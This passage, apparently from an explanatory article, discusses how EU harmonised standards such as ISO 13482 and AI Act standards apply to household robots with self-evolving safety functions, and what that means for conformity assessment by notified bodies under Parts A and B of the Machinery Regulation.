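The presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If the European version of ISO 13482 receives this status under the new regulation, a manufacturer could rely on it for the cup robot's stability or emergency stop, for example. If it contains nothing about keeping a self-evolving control system within its defined task, following it creates no presumption on that point. The learning could still be lawful, but the manufacturer would have to show compliance in some other way, such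 as with a safety cage, test results and an assurance case.

By April 2026, reviewers had nearly finished comparing around 670 existing machinery standards with the new law. The European Commission says it will add restrictions where standards fall short of new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A new template will also require standards writers to list every essential requirement, so a manufacturer should be able to see which ones a standard leaves out.

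Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, the European Union lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act. A general AI standard could help with training data and documentation, but is unlikely to specify how often a home robot may miss someone lying behind a sofa. Ståhl and Romani add that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

A self-evolving safety function would still need assessment by a notified body even if a complete standard existed, but the standard would give the manufacturer and the notified body an agreed set of tests. Without one, they have to agree on the evidence case by case, and two notified bodies might accept different miss rates for the same detector. The lack of suitable standards is also one of the legal grounds for keeping a category in Part A. If good standards for learned safety functions appear, the Commission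 could move these systems to Part B, where manufacturers who fully apply the standards may carry out the assessment themselves.
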